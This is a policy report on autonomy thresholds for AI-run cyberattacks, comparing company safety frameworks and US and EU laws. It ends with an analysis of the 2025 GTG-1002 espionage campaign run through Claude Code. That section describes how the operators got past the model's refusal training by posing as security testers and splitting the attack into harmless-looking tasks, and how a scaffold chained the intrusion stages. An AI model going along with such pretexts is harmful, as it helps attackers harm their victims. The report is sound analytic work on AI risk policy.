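# What AI-run cyberattacks show about autonomy thresholds in AI risk policy

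## Cyberattack stages, AI agents and capability thresholds

In an AI-run cyberattack, an AI does most or all of the hands-on work of breaking into computer systems. AI developers and the security firms that investigate break-ins have published accounts of such attacks since 2025. The leading developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a company names the levels of ability it considers dangerous and commits to certain steps when a model reaches one. Some of those levels, and some laws, depend on how much of a cyberattack an AI can carry out without people. This is hard to measure, and the documented attacks offer a way to compare the possible measures.

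### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages because an attacker usually has to get through one before the next becomes possible, but they disagree on how many there are. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has four. A well-known model from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists 15 goals an attacker may pursue. Five stages are enough to follow the cases in this report.

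The attacker chooses a target. In what the NCSC calls an untargeted attack, the attacker hardly makes a choice, because the aim is to hit as many machines as possible, whoever owns them. In a targeted attack, the attacker singles out an organisation, and the groundwork can take months.

In the next stage, reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target's machines, software and staff, much of it with scanning tools that need little supervision. A person has traditionally decided which findings to pursue.

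Then the attacker gains access, perhaps with a guessed password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. The NCSC guide describes choosing the best way in as the attacker's crucial decision. Most intrusions use flaws that are already public. A zero-day, a flaw that an attacker exploits before the software's maker knows about it, is much more expensive to obtain.

Once inside, the attacker moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, collecting passwords and higher permissions on the way. This stage, called lateral movement, has required the most improvisation because the attacker cannot know the network's layout beforehand. Finally, the attacker takes data, and someone has to judge which files matter, whether to demand a ransom, and when to leave.

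Microsoft (2022) coined the term "human-operated ransomware" for extortion attacks in which people made decisions at every stage, based on what they found in the victim's network. The attackers already used plenty of automation. Software often did the first few minutes of reconnaissance by itself, and ready-made scripts tried to switch off security products. But when a defence blocked one tool, a person chose another. Some groups had access to thousands of potential victims but only enough staff to work through them over several months.

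*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) looks for the stages of an attack where ingenuity, time or specialised skill had been scarce, since AI could change those stages most. It distinguishes two kinds of uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Capability uplift lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift lets an attacker mount more attacks, faster. In early 2025 the researchers judged that AI mostly offered speed and scale, and the model they tested solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Models have improved a lot since, but the distinction still matters because a skilled group that hands its routine work to an AI may gain much more throughput without gaining any new ability.

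### Models, scaffolds and actual autonomy

A language model on its own produces only text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The code and tooling around the model are called the scaffold. In a typical scaffold, a program gives the model a goal, the model replies with a command, the program runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Whoever builds the scaffold also decides whether the cycle ever stops at an approval point, where it waits for a person to authorise the next stage.

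A scaffold can make a very large difference to what a model achieves. In 2025 Anthropic reported tests of language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without help the models failed almost completely. With a cyber toolkit called Incalmo they took over five of the networks fully and four in part. (The researchers had built some of the toolkit with those scenarios in mind, and the attacks relied on known flaws, so the result does not carry over directly to real networks.)

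In ordinary programming, the scaffold seems to matter less to whether a task gets done. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested the same models in different scaffolds and found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The amount of text the model processed per solved task, a rough guide to cost, differed by a factor of up to 40. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which changing the model had a bigger effect. Within one scaffold, a newer Claude model raised the score on a coding test from 49.0% to 73.2%. One plausible interpretation is that scaffolds matter most when the model lacks something the task requires. Either way, a developer who tests a model in one scaffold has measured only that combination, and an attacker may build a better scaffold.

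How autonomous an operation is also depends on how much people choose to delegate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, treats capability as performance on tests and autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet when Anthropic examined real use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how hard a task is for a human and Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. They still suggest that people were using less autonomy than the models could handle. Those people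 were mostly writing software, and a criminal who does not care about breaking someone else's systems may delegate more freely.

An agent can be closely supervised even when no one approves its individual actions, so counting only approvals can overstate its independence. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who sets limits in advance and monitors the work, and attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion between the two.

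### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer must apply stated safeguards or stop. The developer tests new models to see whether they reach that level. The safeguards might be filters that block dangerous requests, access for verified users only, tighter security around the model itself, or a decision not to release it. Ee, Rosen and colleagues note in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that leading developers have begun to trigger their own cybersecurity thresholds.

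Applying a capability threshold depends on testing the model. Developers use security quizzes, "capture-the-flag" puzzles that each test a particular hacking skill, studies that compare people working with and without AI, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks and come closest to a real intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt produced a similar improvement in performance, with no plateau observed. A model's score therefore depends in part on the tester's budget, and an attacker with more money or patience might get further with the same model.

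Simulated networks also tend to lack active defenders, which makes them a poor stand-in for a hardened target, a system that its owner patches, monitors and defends well. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, argues that tests now need such defenders because AI is too capable for the simpler settings. Tests with defenders cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

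Under a capability threshold, a developer acts on what a model could do, ideally before anyone has misused it. A developer can also act on observed use, for instance by closing the account of a customer who is using the model to attack someone. Observed use is firmer evidence than a simulation, but it becomes available only after someone has misused the model and the developer has noticed.

Anthropic both studies the offensive abilities of its strongest models before wide release and bans accounts for misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some 69% of the account holders had used the AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Most of these attackers therefore used AI for preparation and did not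 hand over the work inside the victim's network, which doesn't show whether the models could have done that work. However, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may partly explain the increase.

The same analysis gives a reason to consider autonomy as well as the techniques an attacker uses. The number of techniques only weakly predicted an account's risk score. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques as the highest-scoring one, the operator of an espionage campaign, who stood out because an agent had chained the stages together. Guru and colleagues complained in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no entries for this behaviour. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, which begins to address the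 gap.

### Three candidate triggers

There are at least three ways to turn "how autonomous was it?" into a trigger.

- **Human share** is the fraction of an operation's work that people do. A low share trips the trigger.
- **Chain length** is the number of dependent steps an AI completes without human help, where each step needs the result of an earlier one. Evaluators also express it as the time the task would take a skilled person.
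- **Operational independence** is how far an AI can carry an operation from a general goal to its result with no human decision on the way.

An invented example shows how they can differ. One gang picks a large company and points a ready-made agent at it. The agent works for ten hours but stops three times so that a person can authorise the break-in, approve the move to the customer database and choose which files to copy. The gang's members work for half an hour in total, and the agent never completes more than 15 dependent steps between stops. A second gang spends 80 hours building a scaffold and renting servers, then tells its agent to get customer records from any online shop that runs a certain outdated program. The agent picks a shop, breaks in and copies the records in an hour, in eight steps.

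| Trigger (invented settings) | Large company | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human share: under 10% of working time | Tripped (about 5%) | Not tripped (about 99%) |
| Chain length: over 20 dependent steps | Not tripped (15) | Not tripped (8) |
| Operational independence: no human decision between goal and result | Not tripped | Tripped |

The human-share verdicts depend entirely on counting time. If the gangs' investigators counted important decisions instead, the attack on the large company would not trip the trigger, because people made all of those decisions. Counting actions inside the victim's network would mean that the attack on the shop did trip it, since people took none. Chain length in a real attack gives only a lower bound on the AI's ability. The agent in the large company stopped after 15 steps because its operators wanted it to, and might have managed 60.

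One could combine the three into a single autonomy score. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how groups of AI agents might undermine civilian control, mostly avoids doing so. It lists five dimensions of autonomy, including task duration and delegated authority, and attributes the risk to combinations of them. That is sensible for analysis, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs a threshold.

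### Who sees what in a real attack

Applying any of these triggers to a real attack requires knowing who made which decisions, but each person who publishes an account of an attack sees only part of what happened.

The model's developer has the most complete record of the conversation between operator and agent, including the instructions, commands and pauses, but only for its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably link separate requests from customers' own software into sessions, that a person may review the agent's output where Anthropic cannot observe it, and that some apparently harmful actions may be simulations. An operation looks more autonomous than it was when a person reviews the output unobserved or the operator plans the attack with another company's model. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and the 832 accounts were those with enough detail to classify.

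Incident responders, who investigate on a victim's behalf, can examine the network records, the malware and the damage, but normally not the instructions given to the agent. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that current detection methods are badly equipped to answer basic questions, including whether activity comes from an agent or is directed by a human. Attackers have also begun to divide an operation among several companies' models, so each company sees only a fragment. If attackers run an openly available model on their own machines, no provider has a record.

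Government surveys can count attacks across many victims, but they leave out nearly all the detail. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The survey covers only incidents that organisations had identified and were willing to report, so the true number may be higher. The total doesn't show how many of the attackers used an agent, let alone at which stage a person last made a decision.

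## How company frameworks and laws define dangerous autonomy in cyberattacks

By early 2026, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The companies and lawmakers disagree about whether autonomy matters in defining a dangerous cyberattack. OpenAI and California include it in their definitions, while Google DeepMind and the EU look at how much an AI helps an attacker, whether a person or the AI makes the decisions. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. None of them has set a figure for the human share of the work in an attack.

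### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit wording on autonomy. The company tests its strongest models for three kinds of dangerous ability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That bar is very high, given that the 2017 NotPetya malware, often described as the costliest cyberattack on record, did about $10 billion of damage by a US government estimate.

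A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way is to automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Another is to automate both the search for "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, presumably meaning flaws useful in a real attack, and their exploitation. OpenAI introduces these two routes with the word "including", so a model might also qualify by removing some other bottleneck.

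Automating an entire operation is closest to a chain-length trigger, since the AI has to complete every stage. But OpenAI sets no minimum number of steps or hours, so a short attack counts as much as a long one if the target is well enough defended. The share of work left to humans matters indirectly, because it limits how many victims a group can attack. The ransomware groups that Microsoft described in 2022 had more potential victims than their staff could attack, and a model could remove that bottleneck without fully replacing the staff. If each victim took ten minutes of a person's time, one person could handle 240 victims in a 40-hour week. An operation with a few human approval points could therefore cause the harm OpenAI is concerned about at this level, a large rise in the volume of attacks, even if the AI had arguably not automated it "end-to-end".

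Finding and exploiting flaws is a single skill that fits none of the three triggers. A model could reach High through that skill without moving through a victim's network.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI commits to putting safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. It also commits to tighter security around the model, to safeguards against the model itself misbehaving if the company's own staff will use it on a large scale, and to contributing to better tools and policies for cyberdefence.

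OpenAI reserves Critical for abilities that could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Either of two conditions is enough:

- **Zero-days.** With the help of tools and "without human intervention", the model can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them.
- **Whole attacks.** The model can devise novel strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

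The whole-attack condition is almost exactly a test of operational independence. The zero-day condition also requires the model to work without people, but only in the research before an attack. A model could meet it in a laboratory and still be poor at choosing victims or moving through a network undetected.

A model needs more than autonomy to count as Critical. In the invented example, the gang's agent picked an online shop and copied its customer records without any help, but the shop was running an outdated program, so the target wasn't hardened and the method was probably well known. That attack would be no evidence that the model was Critical, and only weak evidence that it was High. OpenAI insists on novelty on the grounds that operations with new flaws, or new ways of controlling hacked machines, are the hardest to predict. That is a reasonable ground for worrying about them most,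 but this requirement also means that an AI could rob thousands of badly defended shops by itself without meeting the whole-attack condition.

OpenAI commits to a much stronger response at Critical, halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. However, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

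OpenAI also has a category for autonomy itself, called Long-range Autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a High-level cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". It combines chain length with operational independence, and it is the only one of OpenAI's cyber-related definitions that mentions tricking people, where the attack requires that. But it is a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has not yet tied to a threshold. The only stated consequence is that a model already at High or Critical for some other ability needs a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). In the previous version of the framework, autonomy was part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy, which had a higher status. OpenAI downgraded it because it considered its own account of the threat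 too immature.

### Whether version 2 still applies

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. It was still using the 2025 wording in September, when it quoted both Critical conditions as the current test in *Path to Astra* (2026) and concluded that its new model, Astra, had reached the threshold.

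The Astra announcement also describes the company's finding more plainly. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker test than "without human intervention". A researcher who picks the program to study, leaves the model to work for a day, and then steers it away from a dead end has intervened without guiding each step. OpenAI may not have meant anything by the difference, and an announcement doesn't amend the framework. Still, the choice of wording would decide whether a model that needs occasional help is Critical.

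The 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models to be worked out later. For Astra, OpenAI said the safeguards must prevent attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to run whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The newer document has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help that an attacker could get from public sources, along with technical assistance that uses known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

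The small changes could matter, though, because Tier 2 applies when a model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", whereas High doesn't specify who benefits. A model that helped only large criminal groups or government hackers might therefore be High without being Tier 2. The examples for Tier 3 include "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention", which combines wording from the two Critical conditions.

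The governance document also defines harm very differently, covering risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage and losses, from a single incident. OpenAI thus uses nearly the same description of a model's abilities for two levels of harm whose dollar amounts differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The consequences differ as well. If the risk is unacceptable under the governance document, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards, but it doesn't commit to halting development.

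OpenAI also says there that it considers all the evidence when judging whether a model has reached a tier. Test results can help rule out a threshold, but a good score doesn't establish that the model has crossed it. The company treats the abilities a model shows in a one-time test as a minimum, because better scaffolds may draw out more. It has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, so a High or Critical label doesn't always mean that OpenAI has seen the model do what the threshold describes.

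### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyber operations. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that might carry out sabotage, and one covers AI that automates research. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in mid-November 2026.

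Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) mentioned cyber operations but did not set a threshold for them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes the company's view that such capabilities "require significant investigation". Williams and Freund describe the status of cyber operations before 2026 as "active assessment", which was not a formal category. Anthropic removed the references in version 3.0, in February 2026, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to believe these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

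That explanation fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. An attack that cost a few billion dollars would fall far below that threshold. Even so, the omission is awkward for a company that has published so much about AI-run attacks. Anthropic can still restrict a model for its hacking ability, as it did with Mythos, but under this policy it has not stated in advance what level of ability would lead to a restriction.

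Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes how the company assesses and mitigates cyber offence threats. Anthropic published the framework to meet California's requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic leaves legal definitions of catastrophe to its compliance documents.

Anthropic has written a much more precise autonomy threshold for research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, or looks set to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The replacement test is in effect a trigger based on the human share of the work, set at zero, with a price limit. Anthropic has also used chain length: its 2024 tests of general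 autonomy targeted tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Someone could write similar tests for hacking, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't contain any.

### Google DeepMind replaced autonomy with uplift

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels. The "autonomy" level covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The "enablement" level covered models that could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The company has since issued three more versions, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

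Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one remaining cyber level, which is about uplift. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't mention automation or human involvement. It also doesn't specify who receives the help, whereas the equivalent level for chemical and biological weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources.

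The agent's robbery of the online shop would have been good evidence that a model had reached the 2024 autonomy level, because that level was explicitly about weak targets. One such robbery is little evidence that a model meets the 2026 wording, which is about whether the model adds enough harm across all the attacks it might assist.

A good argument for the change is that a person who approves every stage can still do enormous damage with an AI's help, and a threshold based only on autonomy would miss this. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the same company, had also argued for focusing on the stages where AI reduces an attacker's need for scarce skill or time. But expected harm is much harder to observe than autonomy. An investigator can at least try to find out whether a person approved the theft of a database. Estimating uplift requires judging how many attacks would have happened without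 the model, how bad they would have been, and how defenders would have responded.

When a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it before external release. The company doesn't require this for internal use or further development. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for the model, meaning protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The company acknowledges that government hackers might well want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage and considers the cost of stronger security unjustified.

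Google DeepMind can also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, releasing another model may add little risk. This argument is sound for any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a particular problem for a threshold based on expected harm, because outsiders have little to check it against.

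### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers the risk that an AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The NotPetya cyberattack would have been large enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model also acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

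This is an operational-independence test, and California doesn't apply it to weapons. Expert-level help from an AI in making a biological weapon counts as a risk even if a person is in charge throughout, but equally expert help in attacking a power grid seems not to count under the cyberattack provision, because a person is directing the attack. The Act also covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, but a model that follows a criminal's orders isn't doing that. A very damaging attack could therefore fall outside the definition because its operator made two or three decisions.

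Because of the word "meaningful", an attacker's token involvement doesn't change the result. Someone who approves every request without reading it probably doesn't provide meaningful oversight, while someone who chooses the victim and sets the ransom probably does. Many cases in between are unclear because the Act doesn't define the word.

SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks that large developers must address but lets each company choose the level of capability at which it acts. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

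New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a shorter test. It covered an AI that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct would be a serious crime if a person had committed it. The difference in wording would matter if an operator watched an agent's progress on a screen all day but never touched the keyboard. That person would arguably be supervising the agent, which would put the attack outside California's definition, but would not have intervened, so the attack would still meet New York's original test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

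The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's safety duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to follow such rules, restates the Code's description of cyber offence as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could do this by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by greatly increasing the impact of an attack. As in Google DeepMind's framework, the criterion is uplift, regardless of whether a person is in control.

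Elsewhere in the template, METR lists autonomy among the abilities a developer should consider, and a lack of oversight among the circumstances that affect risk. A European assessment could therefore give weight to autonomy without making it a condition.

A company that operates in both places has to combine the two approaches. In its governance document, OpenAI uses the European description for cyber offence. It has a separate heading, loss of control, for autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is the broader way to combine them, since an attack with a human in charge still counts as a cyber risk.

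METR notes that the Code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, though each company should have at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. METR's example of a cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR proposes testing for this by checking whether the model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

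So METR starts with operational independence but ends up measuring chain length. The great advantage of the eight-hour figure is that people can check it, but someone else chooses the goal of each challenge, so a model could pass and still be bad at deciding whom to attack or when to stop. METR doesn't present the tier as a recommendation and warns that its safeguards may be insufficient. They include identity checks on customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities, and security strong enough to keep most malicious attackers from stealing the model. A company should have that security in place before developing the model.

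### The wording compared

| Text | What it covers | Closest trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Chain length, with no minimum | Safeguards before release, tighter security |
| OpenAI, High | Automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None | Safeguards before release, tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, without human intervention | Operational independence, in exploit research only | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
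| OpenAI, Critical | Novel whole attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Operational independence | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | A long sequence of actions without human direction | Chain length and operational independence | Misalignment report, if the model is already High or Critical |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | None | None specific to cyber |
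| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | None (uplift) | Safety case before external release |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Operational independence | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Catastrophic crime by an AI with no meaningful human intervention | Operational independence | Written safety protocol |
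| EU Code of Practice | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | None (uplift) | Define risk tiers, reduce risk to an acceptable level |
| METR's example tier | 50% success on challenges that take an expert eight hours | Chain length | Strong security before development, customer checks before release |

Most of these entries depend on words that the drafters did not define. "Hardened" is probably the most important. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, so the undefined word "reasonably" is part of the difference between adding safeguards and halting development. A company that installs every update promptly but has nobody watching its network at night could count as hardened, reasonably hardened or neither. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closer to a definition. One of its levels covered automated,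 end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, and it gave full patching and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) as examples. An evaluator can check both, but neither involves a defender who responds to the attack.

"Many" has a similar problem. To explain its decision on Astra, OpenAI cited benchmark results and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but it didn't say how many systems count as "many". The phrase "all severity levels" is also odd if taken literally, since a model that found only the most dangerous flaws would fail the condition. OpenAI presumably meant that the range must include the worst flaws.

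"Human intervention" is ambiguous in at least two ways. First, it is unclear whether preparation counts. The gang that robbed the online shop spent 80 hours building a scaffold before its agent acted. If preparation counts, hardly any attack is free of human intervention. If it doesn't, operators can make an attack look independent by writing detailed rules beforehand for which victims to choose and which files to take. Second, it is unclear which human acts during an operation count. A person might approve a stage, correct a mistake, restart a crashed program or pay for another server, but only some of these acts affect the course of the attack.

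The word "can" also needs a definition. A model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts can, in a sense, do it, and that success rate may be enough for a criminal who can cheaply try a thousand victims. The same model would be much less useful against a single well-monitored target, where the first failure might alert the defenders. METR's example includes a success rate and a cost limit. OpenAI's thresholds include neither, although the governance document includes consistency among its examples for Tier 2.

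OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify how general a "high level desired goal" has to be. An evaluator could tell a model to "make money from badly protected companies" or to "steal the customer database of this particular bank" and claim to have tested the same threshold. The first instruction is certainly general, but the second already specifies the victim and what to steal, two of the decisions that people have traditionally made themselves, while leaving every technical choice to the AI.

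## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and published its report in November.

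In a shorter web version of its report, Anthropic (2025) called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Whether the campaign would meet an autonomy threshold depends on how much those decisions count. Almost all the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic.

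### Who decided and who acted

Before attacking anyone, the group built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools. The scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude, and tracked progress over several days. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. The operators also had to get past Claude's training to refuse requests to help with attacks, which they did by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences and by giving it tasks that looked harmless out of context.

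A person then typed in a target and, in Klein's description, clicked a button. Claude scanned the target's systems, catalogued the services running on them and looked for possible weaknesses. It did this with almost no guidance and against several organisations at once. It then reported its findings and, according to Klein, did not go on to the next stage until a person had reviewed them.

To gain access, Claude identified a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code against the target to check that it worked. A person then read Claude's report and approved the break-in, so hostile contact with the target had begun before this approval. In one example that Anthropic published, Claude spent one to four hours on the sequence from the first scan to exploring the internal network, and the person spent two to ten minutes.

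Inside the network, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and used them to move around. Anthropic isn't consistent about how much of this people approved. In its overview, the operators authorise the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its detailed account of this stage, they review the credentials and authorise access only to "particularly sensitive systems". If the detailed account is right, Claude could have moved through much of a network without human approval.

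Claude then searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value, and a person approved the final selection of what the group would take. In Anthropic's second example, Claude worked on this for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Claude also created a hidden account in that example so the group could return later, and Anthropic lists no separate approval for it. The operators may have asked for the account in advance, but leaving a way back into a victim's network is a serious step, and nobody seems to have reviewed it at the time.

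In the same example, Claude downloads its results before the person approves, so it is unclear what the approval was for. Guru and colleagues partly clarified this in June 2026, writing that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records but a person directed the final transfer to the group's own machine.

Claude kept detailed notes throughout, so an operator could pause a campaign or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic's estimates of human effort presumably don't include those teams' work.

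Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Some took only a few words. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Klein's examples, including "yes, continue" and "don't continue". California's test of "meaningful" human oversight could depend on whether the operator had read Claude's findings before responding, but Anthropic's records would look much the same either way.

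### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, based on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. The web version originally said thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected it the next day. Anthropic also found a large gap between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, and took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining them to a person.

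The tempo is good evidence that software was issuing most of the commands, but much weaker evidence for a particular percentage. Anthropic can see how long an operator took to reply to a report from Claude, but not whether the operator spent that time checking passwords, consulting a superior or taking a break. The company hasn't explained how it derived a percentage from the tempo.

Anthropic has also described the figure in several ways. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team that studies its models' dangerous abilities, gave two more versions in sworn testimony in December 2025, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

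| Version | What Claude did 80 to 90 percent of | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Tactical work | People's share of total effort |
| Web version | The campaign | Not stated |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required people | Not stated |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks | Tasks in which people reviewed Claude's output and directed it |

These are different quantities. Choosing the victims is a strategic decision, so a share of "tactical work" excludes it, however important it was. A count of tasks gives a quick scan the same weight as the decision to steal a database. None of the versions clearly includes the work of building the scaffold. Measured by working time, the human share in the two published examples may be far below 10 percent.

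Graham also offered a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. Ten out of eleven people is about 91 percent, so this may be the same estimate in another form. But it better describes what the group gained, which was throughput uplift. One operator could attack many more organisations than before, even if the attacks themselves were nothing new. Anthropic hasn't explained how it arrived at ten people.

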